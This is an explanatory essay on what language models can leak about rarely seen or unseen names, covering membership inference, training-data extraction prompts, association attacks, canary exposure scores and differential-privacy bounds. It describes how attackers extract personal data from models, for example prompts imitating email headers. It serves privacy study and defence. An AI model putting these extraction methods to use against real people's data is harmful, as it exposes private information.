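# What a language model can leak about names it saw rarely or never

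## How a model learns from names, and what counts as a leak

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its makers start with a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and tune the weights until the network predicts a very large collection of writing well. That writing includes information about people, from sources such as staff pages, mailing lists and court judgments. When a mail provider or a hospital trains its own model, the writing can also include private messages or clinical notes. Some of this information remains in the weights, and someone with access to the finished model can sometimes extract it. Researchers call this memorisation, a term that covers any change in a model's output that comes from particular training examples rather than from general patterns in the language.

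Most people's names appear in a language model's training data a few times or never. Whether this means the model can leak little or nothing about them depends on how training works and on what counts as a leak.

### Tokens and training

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and an unusual surname typically takes up several of them.

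Marit Quenvold is an invented person from the Norwegian town of Bodø. Suppose that one web page in the training text correctly gives her hometown and email address in the sentence "Marit Quenvold, a native of Bodø, answers mail at heron52@example.org."

Models of the GPT type, which include nearly all current chatbots, learn by predicting the next token from the tokens before it. At every position in the sentence the network outputs a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability $p$ that went to the token that really comes next, and charges the network a loss of $-\log p$. For the whole sentence the loss is the sum

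$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens. If the network gives "Bodø" one chance in a thousand after "Marit Quenvold, a native of", that position costs about 10 bits (logarithms to base 2). If it gives "Bodø" one chance in two, the position costs 1 bit. The program then shifts every weight very slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and moves on to other text, which pushes the same weights in other directions.

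This procedure works the same way whether the model is learning Norwegian geography or where Marit Quenvold comes from. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the perfect solution to the training task would be to memorise the continuation of every passage. Large models come nowhere near that. Their average loss on new text is almost the same as on their training text, which many people wrongly took as a sign that they memorise hardly anything. A few passages can have a far lower loss than they should without noticeably changing an average over billions of tokens.

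Training often passes over the same text more than once, so the relevant measure for a name is its exposure count, the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by the number of passes. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model that Carlini and colleagues attacked, with about 12 passes over its data, so a name that appeared once had an exposure count of about 12.

BERT, a Google model from 2018, instead learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Training picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank and 10% with a random other token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The network then learns to predict the originals (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It can thus learn to fill "Bodø" into a sentence about Marit Quenvold, and "Quenvold" into a sentence about Bodø. But it learns to predict only the picked tokens, and each token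 has a 15% chance of being picked on a given pass, so a name that appears once will usually serve only as context for other words.

A left-to-right model is trained to predict every token on every pass, but only from the tokens to its left. In the example sentence, the model uses the name to predict the town, but never the town to predict the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. If the page named her again after the word "Bodø", that second mention would give some reinforcement for predicting her name from the town.

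### Four kinds of leak

Someone with access to a model might learn four different things about Marit Quenvold.

- **That her name was in the training text.** The attacker already has the name and wants to know whether the page was there. Judging this from the model's behaviour is membership inference.
- **A passage that contains her name.** The attacker types the words that come before the passage, or samples a great deal of output at random, and the model reproduces the sentence. Getting a model to output a specific string from its training text is extraction.
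- **A fact, given the name.** The attacker types "The email address of Marit Quenvold is" and gets heron52@example.org. This is association.
- **The name, given a fact.** The attacker has the address, or the town, and asks whose it is. This is association in reverse.

Membership inference is generally the least revealing of the four, though not always for the person concerned. If the training text consists of a clinic's records, the mere presence of a name is medical information. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) studies the attack for single names, phone numbers and similar items. The attacker has a sentence with one slot blanked out and a candidate to put in it, and tries to determine whether that candidate stood in that slot in the training text. One of the paper's methods compares the candidate's probability with the average probability of a handful of alternatives of similar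 length and frequency. "Marit Quenvold" is improbable in any sentence, so the attacker checks whether it is more probable than similar names, which suggests that it stood in the slot even if its probability is low.

Their definition also shows that "the name was in the text" is ambiguous, since a name missing from one sentence may appear in another. Satvaty and colleagues built a harder version of their test in which every wrong candidate occurred elsewhere in the training data, and an easier one in which none did. An attack that does well only on the easier version may be detecting that a name appeared somewhere in the training data, but not which sentence it appeared in.

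The line between extraction and association comes from Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, a public corpus that was part of the training text of GPT-Neo, an open model. When they gave the largest GPT-Neo they tested (2.7 billion parameters, that is, weights) the 200 tokens that came before an address, it produced the right address in 8.8% of cases. When they gave it only the words "the email address of", the person's name and "is", it got one address right out of the 3,238. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email raised this to 40, or 1.2%, probably because it matched a longer stretch of the original text. So the weights held a good many addresses that the owner's name alone did not bring out. (Huang and colleagues use "memorisation"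 for the narrower ability to continue a training passage, which is extraction in the sense above.)

An attacker who can supply the 200 preceding tokens usually already has the page, including the address. An attacker who has only a name is more worrying, and needs the model to associate that name with the address.

Reverse association can fail even where association works. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, using 30 facts for each word order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the name first, the model gave the description from the name 50% of the time but the name from the description 0% of the time. When they put the description first, it gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After name-first training,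 a model given the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set, so the right name was not just narrowly missing from the output.

The training objective seems to be the cause. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) repeated the celebrity test with several training methods. Ordinary next-token training again scored close to 0% in reverse, while a BERT model trained with BERT-style blanks reached 86.4%. When they changed the blanking so that it never hid the name, the BERT model fell to 0%. The size of the gap between models is hard to interpret because they differ in more than the training objective, but the fall to 0% within a single model is clean evidence. Their measurements of the network's internal states suggest that even a model that answers in both directions stores a separate entry for each.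 A GPT-type model trained on the example sentence might therefore give Marit Quenvold's address when asked about her, but be unable to identify her from the address.

Models are sometimes better at getting from a description to a name than from a name to a description. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chat logs under random usernames into the training text of their own models. Given a username, the models picked the right personality description out of ten about as often as chance. Given the description, their best model picked the right username out of ten 34% of the time when the chats occurred 64 times in the training text.

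A model can answer correctly without a leak of any of these kinds. The ending of "Quenvold" looks Norwegian, so a model with no training examples about her could guess that she is from Norway and be right. The baseline guess is the success rate of such guessing without any memory of the person. A measured success rate shows memorisation only if it is higher than this baseline. The address heron52 is a better test than the town, because nothing in the name points to it.

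### How to measure a leak

The extraction rate is the share of targets that a model reproduces exactly. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training text of the Pythia models. They gave each model the tokens that preceded each target and let it continue with its most probable token at every step. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the targets exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. An extraction rate applies only to the kind of prompt used to measure it. As the Enron addresses show, the same model can have a rate near 9% with the original context and near zero without it.

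The AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates true cases from false ones, in membership inference and other tasks. It stands for the area under the curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms. For names, it is the probability that a randomly chosen name from the training text scores higher than a randomly chosen name from outside it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all the names, an attack can have an AUC barely above 0.5 and still identify a few people with near certainty. Satvaty and colleagues therefore also report how many true members an attack finds when it may raise a false alarm on only 5% of the others.

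A text that scores high on one measure of leakage may not score high on another. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites earlier work in which a text's vulnerability to membership inference did not directly correlate with its risk of extraction.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced k-eidetic memorisation to describe how rare a memorised string was. A string is k-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model output it and it appears in at most k training examples. Memorisation is troubling when k is small, since memorising a common word is harmless but memorising a phone number from a single page is not. For GPT-2, a training example is a whole web page, so k counts pages, not occurrences. If Marit Quenvold's address appeared three times on one page and nowhere else, it would have k = 1, but its exposure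 count over 12 passes would be 36. A string that appeared in only one document can therefore be processed dozens of times during training.

The last measure needs a canary, an artificial secret that researchers put into the training text a known number of times. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". They drew the digits at random, so general knowledge of language could not make that number more probable than another, and any advantage it had after training came from memorization. This comparison doesn't work with natural text, because a model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of unrelated words, whichever of the two was in its training text.

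After training, one computes the probability of every possible secret of the same format, sorts them from most to least probable, and finds the rank of the one that was really there. The exposure score (which is not the exposure count) is

$$\text{exposure score} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Suppose the secret is a six-digit number, so there are 1,000,000 candidates and $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$. If the secret ranks first, its score is $19.9 - 0$, or about 20 bits, the maximum for this format. If it ranks 1,000th, the score is about 10. If it ranks 500,000th, in the middle of the list, the score is $19.9 - 18.9 = 1$. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the model's list.

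By the formula, an exposure of 0 is the score of the secret that ranks last, although *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) describes it as no memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing usually scores above 0. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates that chance alone gives a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.44. A quarter of canaries will score 2 or more by chance, and an eighth 3 or more. A score of 3 on a single canary is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, while a score of 15 is very strong evidence.

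A canary can also rank first without being the model's most likely output. In the experiment with 281265017, the canary ranked first among a billion candidates, but after the words "The random number is" alone, the most probable next digit was 0, not 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately. It also notes that the score depends on the set of candidates, so 20 bits out of a possible 20 is a different result from 20 out of a possible 30. Candidates are harder to choose for personal names than for digits, because ranking "Quenvold" against "Smith" and "Hansen" would mostly measure how common those surnames are.

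### Two claims about rare names

The first claim is that a model has memorised nothing about a name it never saw. If no training text contains the name Marit Quenvold, no training example about her by name can have changed what the model outputs. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) make a cautious version of this claim in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*. In a footnote about hospital patients whose names never occur in their own records, they write that language models are unlikely to memorise names they are not exposed to.

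The second claim is "rarely seen, so little memorised". If the page with her address is the only one that mentions her, the model should retain almost nothing about her. This claim is about how much the model retains, and it could hold for one kind of leak but not another. After training on that one page, the model might reveal her address to someone who pastes in the sentences before it, but reveal nothing to someone who types only her name.

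## The argument: from a name never seen to a name seen rarely

Lehman and colleagues used the first claim to decide which patients to test. They left out the 18,614 patients, of 46,520, whose names appear in none of the hospital notes, because one "cannot reasonably hope to recover information regarding tokens" that the model has not observed. They must mean names here, since a surname like Quenvold breaks up into pieces that any model has met many times in other words. For Marit Quenvold, the full argument runs:

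1. Anything the model holds about her came in through its training data.
2. Her name does not occur in the training data.
3. If her name does not occur in the data, the data carry no information about her.
4. So the model holds no information about her.

For a name that occurs rarely, the argument needs other premises:

5. Her name occurs in only a few training records.
6. Adding or removing a few records changes the model only slightly.
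7. So the model holds little about her that it would not have held without those records.

Lehman and colleagues implicitly assume that a missing name means missing information, which is false in some ordinary situations. A few records provably cannot change a model much under some training procedures, but they can under others.

### No information in, no information out

Let $S$ be a fact about Marit Quenvold, such as her hometown. Let $D$ be the whole of the training data and $M$ the finished model, with all its weights. All three are random variables: an outsider does not know the town, the data could have been different, and training usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order. The mutual information $I(S;M)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces the outsider's uncertainty about the fact, on average:

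$$I(S;M) = \sum_{s,m} P(s,m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s,m)}{P(s)\,P(m)}.$$

Here $s$ and $m$ run over the possible facts and the possible models, $P(s,m)$ is the probability that they occur together, and $P(s)$ and $P(m)$ are their separate probabilities. If the fact and the model are independent, then $P(s,m) = P(s)P(m)$, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0.

Suppose the outsider considers 1,024 towns equally likely, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. A model that identifies the town supplies all 10 bits, while one that only narrows the list to 64 towns in northern Norway supplies 4.

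The premise that everything came in through the training data means that $I(S;M \mid D) = 0$. For someone who already has the data, the model adds nothing about the fact, because beyond the data it depends only on random choices that have nothing to do with her. Now count the information that the data and the model jointly carry about $S$, in two different orders:

$$I(S;D,M) = I(S;D) + I(S;M \mid D) = I(S;M) + I(S;D \mid M).$$

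The term $I(S;M \mid D)$ is 0, and $I(S;D \mid M)$ cannot be negative. This leaves

$$I(S;M) \le I(S;D),$$

the data processing inequality. Training can lose information about Marit Quenvold but cannot create any. If the data are independent of her hometown, the right-hand side is 0 and the model reveals nothing about it. The same reasoning covers whatever an attacker does with the model afterwards. The replies depend on her hometown only through the weights, so no prompt gets around the inequality, however clever it is.

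For this to work, $D$ has to include everything that shaped the product. If a company writes a filter that stops its chatbot from discussing a particular person, that person's name is in the product even if no training text contained it.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the same point about deleting data. If nobody trains a model on a given web domain, the text of that domain cannot have affected the weights, but they argue that this guarantees nothing about outputs. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, and the model could still draw something very like him. They therefore distinguish information that training observes directly from latent information, which a model learns from patterns across many examples. $I(S;D)$ includes both kinds, because it measures everything the data carry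 about the fact, even indirectly. The absence of a name from the data therefore rules out only the most direct way for a model to learn the fact.

### What the attacker already knows

Even data that have nothing to do with a person can reveal something about her to someone with the right background knowledge. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, illustrate this with a database of average heights and an attacker who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker can use the database to work out her height, even though she is not in it.

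A language model can do the same. Suppose it has learned the address of the harbour office in Bodø and has never seen a word about Marit Quenvold. Someone who knows that she lives above the harbour office can get her address from it. If $K$ stands for what the attacker already knows, the inequality that matters is

$$I(S;M \mid K) \le I(S;D \mid K),$$

and the right-hand side can be large even when $I(S;D)$ is 0. So the data have to be independent of the fact given everything the attacker knows, which is a lot to ask. Dwork and Smith report that the inventors of differential privacy had originally hoped to prove that access to a database never helps anyone violate an individual's privacy. They gave up on this because no useful database can meet that standard against arbitrary side knowledge.

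General patterns, such as what Norwegian surnames look like, also belong in $K$. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) reports a definition of memorisation by Gavin Brown and colleagues as the mutual information between the model and its training data, given the true distribution that the data came from. This definition excludes anything a model could have learned equally well from fresh text of the same kind, including such patterns.

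### Information without the name

Suppose the training data include a local newspaper report that the harbour master of Bodø, whom it doesn't name, is on leave with depression. If Marit Quenvold is the harbour master, the data contain a medical fact about her. Someone who types only her name gets nothing from that article, unless other text connects her with the job. But someone who knows her job can ask about the harbour master. The model then does hold information about her, though it may be unable to retrieve it from her name.

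Models can sometimes work out for themselves which name fits a description. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. Afterwards the model could often identify the place as Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food, although no training document had identified it. The model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead, so it had probably worked out the identity during training.

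The harbour master's case is quite different, though. The researchers supplied about 5,000 training examples for each place, and GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. They also call the effect unreliable. The result shows that a model can sometimes learn who or what a text is about when the name is left out, but it does not show that a model could identify a private person from one or two anonymous mentions.

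*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a case closer to that of an anonymous author. GPT-4o first learned facts about named, invented chatbots, then trained on examples of how one of them behaved. It could use the earlier facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. If a capable model can do the same with people, it could use a single page that describes someone by name to link her to text she wrote anonymously. The number of times her name occurs would then understate how much information the model had about her.

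Usernames cause a more mundane version of the problem. If Marit Quenvold posts on a forum as heron52, the training text may contain hundreds of her messages but never her name. Her name would then have an exposure count of zero even though the model was trained on her messages, and anyone who knows her email address can guess the username. Nicknames, maiden names and misspellings can also keep a search for someone's name from finding text about them.

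Text about a relative can also leak information about her. Suppose the training text includes an obituary of her father that mentions Huntington's disease. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so anyone who knows she is his daughter would raise their estimate of her risk from a small fraction of a percent to 50%. Because the surname is so unusual, a prompt with her full name shares several tokens with the obituary, and the model might link her to the disease even for someone who knows nothing about the family.

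A name can also be missing from one stage of training and present in another. Lehman and colleagues started most of their models from a BERT that had already trained on other text, so "not observed" means only that a name was missing from the hospital notes. This did no harm in their experiment because they had given the patients random names from US government lists, and no earlier text could connect those names with the patients' illnesses. A hospital that trained on real names would not have this protection, because a patient whose name is missing from the notes might well be in the news or on Wikipedia. $D$ therefore has to include the data from every stage of training and, if a developer trains on text that another model wrote, the data behind that model as well.

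Finally, the absence of a name can reveal information. In Lehman and colleagues' data, patients whose names appear have about 45 notes each, compared with about 14 for those whose names never appear. Someone who knows that Marit Quenvold was a patient, and finds that her name was not in the training text, can infer that her record is probably short. If a company deletes every page about people who ask it to, the absence of an otherwise well-documented person suggests that she asked. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, show that filtering and deduplication make the presence of one record depend on others. A record's absence can therefore reveal someone else's record, and a privacy guarantee that covers only the training step can fail.

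### Why "rarely" does not follow from "never"

Once a single page with the fact is in the training data, the data processing inequality gives no useful bound. $I(S;D)$ is 10 bits whether her hometown is on one page or a thousand, so the inequality allows the model to hold all 10.

A training procedure can obey the inequality and still leak rare names. For example, a program could copy into the model every sentence that occurs exactly once in the data and discard the rest. It would leak the rare names and no others. Nobody trains language models like this, but the logic allows it. So inferring little memorisation from few occurrences requires some fact about how training works.

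A small amount of mutual information also doesn't rule out a complete leak, because mutual information is an average. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the training text contains her six-digit door code, and that the model reveals the whole code if it does. The code contains about 20 bits of information, so the mutual information is only about 0.02 bits.

There is even a theoretical reason to expect a model to memorise a lot about what it rarely saw. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study several simple classification tasks in which each training example is a list of $d$ numbers. They prove that a learner with only a handful of examples must retain an amount of information about them proportional to $d$ if it is to be accurate. The necessary amount falls as examples become more plentiful, because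 the learner can average out their particulars and keep the pattern. Neel and Chang describe a related earlier result of Feldman's, that when data contain many small subgroups, a learner has to memorise some individual labels to do well on new cases.

These theorems apply to learners that are accurate on rare cases, and a language model need not be one. It could be wrong about almost everyone whose name appears once, and its average loss would hardly rise. So the results show only that no general law of learning prevents language models from memorising rare names, not that they do memorise them.

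### Differential privacy as the missing premise

According to Dwork and Smith, the standard that replaced the impossible one measures how much more an attacker can learn about a person because her record is in the data, rather than everything the attacker can learn about her. An attacker can learn Terry Gross's height whether or not she is in the database, so learning it no longer counts as a breach.

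The definition, for a training procedure $A$, compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them has one additional record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and for every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in W].$$

$A(D)$ is the model produced by training on $D$. The probabilities come from the random choices in training, with the data held fixed. $W$ can be any set of models, such as all those that answer with Marit Quenvold's door code when someone asks for it. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can matter. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the record has no effect. At 0.1 it can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, at 1 by at most 2.7, and at 5 by at most 148. Dwork and Smith mostly have values from 0.01 to about 1.1 in mind.

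This is the premise that a few records make little difference, in exact form. If $k$ records contain the code, one can take them out one at a time. Each removal changes the probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so together they change it by at most

$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon} \times e^{\varepsilon} \times \cdots \times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k \text{ times}} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

The name for this is group privacy. The protection weakens with every additional record, and it does so exponentially.

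### A worked example

Let the door code be a random six-digit number that occurs in $k$ training records and nowhere else. Take out all $k$ records and train the model. By the data processing inequality this model holds nothing about the code, so an attacker with one guess is right with probability one in a million. That is the baseline guess. Now put the records back. The attacker's chance can rise to at most

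$$e^{k\varepsilon} \times 0.000001.$$

The argument for a name never seen is the starting point for a name seen rarely, and differential privacy limits how much a few records can change what an attacker can infer from there.

| Records with the code ($k$) | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000074 | 0.00015 |
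| 2 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000074 | 0.000055 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.0000013 | 0.000020 | 0.00040 | empty |
| 5 | 0.0000016 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | empty |
| 10 | 0.0000027 | 0.022 | empty | empty |
| 14 | 0.0000041 | empty | empty | empty |

The bound is "empty" when the formula gives more than 1, because no probability can exceed 1 anyway. For this code, that happens once $k$ exceeds $13.8/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker's chance of success is less than three in a million for one record and at most about one in 45 for ten. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the bound is empty at three records. An empty bound is not evidence of a leak, since the actual probability may be far below the upper limit.

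The number $k$ counts records, not exposures, and a record is whatever unit the guarantee covers. If the unit is a whole web page, repeats within the page do not raise $k$. Neither do further passes over the data, because $\varepsilon$ already covers the entire training run. With a shorter unit, a single long document can span several records.

$k$ also has to include the records that contain the code without naming her. If another page prints the code next to her nickname and isn't counted in $k$, that page stays in the training data used for the comparison. The attacker's baseline chance of guessing the code is then no longer one in a million, and may be close to 1.

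### Facts that are easier to guess

Most facts about people are much easier to guess than a six-digit code. Suppose an attacker could guess Marit Quenvold's hometown half the time without any record of her. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $k = 1$ the formula gives $2.7 \times 0.5$, which is already more than 1. But a better bound exists. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, consider an attacker who may send the model any number of prompts and then submits a short list of guesses. If $\kappa$ (kappa) is the baseline guess, given everything the attacker knows and the rest of the training data, then the chance of success with one record is at most

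$$\min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right).$$

The first term comes from the worked example. The second comes from applying the definition to the attacker's failures. Without the record, the attacker fails with probability at least $1-\kappa$, and including the record can reduce that probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For the hometown, adding the second term gives a limit of 0.82 instead of no limit.

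Che and colleagues also prove that for many values of $\kappa$ nobody can improve on this bound without knowing more about the training procedure. They construct a private but artificial procedure under which an attacker succeeds exactly as often as the bound allows.

For several records, we apply the bound repeatedly, using each result as the new $\kappa$. For the door code at $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives the same limits as the simple formula up to 13 records, where the limit is 0.44. At 14 records, where the simple formula is empty, the limit is 0.79, and at 15 it is 0.92. The tighter bound never becomes completely empty, but these limits are too high to give much protection. It is mainly useful for facts that are easy to guess.

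Che and colleagues also give a rule for how unpredictable a secret must be. To keep the attacker's chance below a risk level $\tau$ (tau), it is enough that

$$H_\infty \ge 1.44\,k\varepsilon + \log_2(m/\tau),$$

where $m$ is the number of guesses on the attacker's list and $H_\infty$, the min-entropy, is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the likeliest value. The door code has 19.9 bits. With one guess and a tolerable risk of 1%, the last term uses up 6.6 of them. At $\varepsilon = 1$ each record uses up another 1.44, so the code can stand nine records and no more.

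In one of their simulations at $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker with four guesses succeeded 41% of the time at finding a secret with only 2.5 bits of min-entropy. The attacker would have been right 35.5% of the time without any access to the system, so the 41% does not show that the guarantee failed. Under the same conditions, the attacker found a random 10-bit secret only 1% of the time. A high success rate for an easily guessed fact may thus be almost entirely guesswork, which a privacy guarantee cannot prevent.

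### The δ term, and a model with a guarantee

In practice, developers nearly always use a weaker definition with a second parameter, $\delta$ (delta):

$$\Pr[A(D) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in W] + \delta.$$

They need it because the usual training method, which Neel and Chang describe, adds random noise from a bell curve, and noise of this kind satisfies the definition only with a small $\delta$. At each step, the program works out how each record in a random batch would change the weights, and scales down any change larger than a fixed limit. It then averages the changes and adds the noise before it updates the weights. The limit caps the influence of any one record, and the noise hides most of what is left.

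The $\delta$ term allows for rare outcomes in which the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ does not hold, and these can include complete disclosure. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability $\delta$, and otherwise ignores it, satisfies the weaker definition even with $\varepsilon = 0$. With a million records and $\delta$ at one in a million, it exposes one person on average, so $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

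For the door code, $\delta$ is simply an extra term in the attacker's chance of success. With $k$ records it grows to

$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.000001$, the limit for one record rises from 0.0000027 to 0.0000037. For ten records, $\delta_k$ is 0.013, and the limit rises from 0.022 to 0.035.

Google trained the language model VaultGemma from scratch with a guarantee of this kind. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its parameters as $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. This $\delta$ is small enough to ignore here. If the door code occurred in one sequence, an attacker would have at most about seven chances in a million of getting it from the model. With six sequences the limit would be 0.16, and with seven the simple formula would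 give a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. Sinha and McKenna similarly say that the model "essentially does not know" a fact from a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. Consistent with this, Diwan, Wang and Alabi found, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, that VaultGemma exactly completes 7.6% of a set of passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection.

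The guarantee also depends on how the text is divided. Google splits long documents into several sequences, so a long court judgment that names Marit Quenvold throughout would count as several records. Sinha and McKenna note that when data can be matched to users, it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a unit.

Most language models are trained in the ordinary way, without capping the influence of a record or adding noise to hide it. No theorem of this kind limits what such a model retains from a few records, so researchers have to measure it. There is also no fixed number of mentions that is safe for every model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that extraction rises sharply with repetition, but where this rise occurs differs substantially between models, and even between training runs.

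## Rare tokens and rare names are different things

A name that never appeared in a model's training data usually consists of common tokens. But some vocabularies have a token for a person's username even though the username rarely appeared in training. The model may contain no information about the person, yet anyone who reads the vocabulary can see that the username existed.

### How a tokeniser splits a surname

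A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary before they train the model, often from a smaller collection of text. GPT-2 and most later models use byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, and joins the pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2).

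Suppose a tiny text contains "hansen" ten times, "olsen" six times and "ten" twice. In this example, when pairs tie, the one that comes first is joined.

| Merge | New token | Count | "hansen" becomes | "quenvold" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | en | 18 | h, a, n, s, en | q, u, en, v, o, l, d |
| 2 | sen | 16 | h, a, n, sen | no change |
| 3 | ha | 10 | ha, n, sen | no change |
| 4 | han | 10 | han, sen | no change |
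| 5 | hansen | 10 | hansen | no change |
| 6 | ol | 6 | no change | q, u, en, v, ol, d |
| 7 | olsen | 6 | no change | no change |

The text never mentions Quenvold, but the tokeniser can still split the name by applying the same merges in the same order. The common surname becomes one token and Quenvold becomes six. A real vocabulary has many more merges and might split Quenvold into only three or four pieces, all learned from other words.

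BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, also builds long entries by merging short ones. It picks the merge that most raises the probability of the text, which favours pairs whose parts seldom occur apart. To split a word, it takes the longest entry that fits the beginning, then repeats this with what is left. With the vocabulary above, this gives the same six pieces. Neither method normally merges across a space, so even a famous person's full name is at least two tokens.

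Even first names are rarely single tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenisers. All 12 split about 95% of the names into several tokens. Of the remaining 23,095 names, 4,052 were a single token in every tokeniser. For example, a tokeniser may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

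A model can write a name it never saw. The probability of "Quenvold" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what comes before it, and none of those probabilities is zero. So a name's appearance in a model's output does not by itself show that the name was in the training text.

### What training does to an entry that never occurs

Suppose the vocabulary did have an entry that never occurs in the training text. Every entry has an input vector, a list of numbers that enters the network wherever the token occurs, and an output vector, which the network uses to score the token as a possible next one. Let $h$ be the hidden state, the vector that the network computes at a given position from the text so far, and let $u_i$ be the output vector of entry $i$. The score is $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

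$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the token that really comes next is $y$, the loss is $L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ (with natural logarithms). Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y])\,h,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Plain gradient descent subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate $\eta$ (eta). So the output vector of the right token moves towards $h$, by $\eta(1-p_y)h$, and every other output vector moves away from $h$, by $\eta p_i h$.

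Suppose the next token is "en", and the network gave it a probability of 0.2 and an unused entry a probability of 0.00002. The update moves the vector for "en" towards the hidden state by $0.8\,\eta h$. It moves the unused entry's vector away by $0.00002\,\eta h$, which lowers that entry's score at that position by $0.00002\,\eta \lVert h \rVert^2$. Because the unused entry is never the next token, its vector is pushed away from the hidden state at every position in the training text, and the pushes weaken as its probability falls.

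The input vector of a token that never occurs in training receives no gradient, because its gradient is a sum over the positions where the token occurs. Without other influences, it keeps its random initial values. Many developers use weight decay, however, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, an unused input vector shrinks after $T$ steps to about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of its original length. With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 100,000 steps, this is 5%. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such vectors near zero in version 1.7 of the open model OLMo, which uses this kind of weight decay. In the Pythia models, the decay affects only weights that a training step uses, so unused vectors keep their length.

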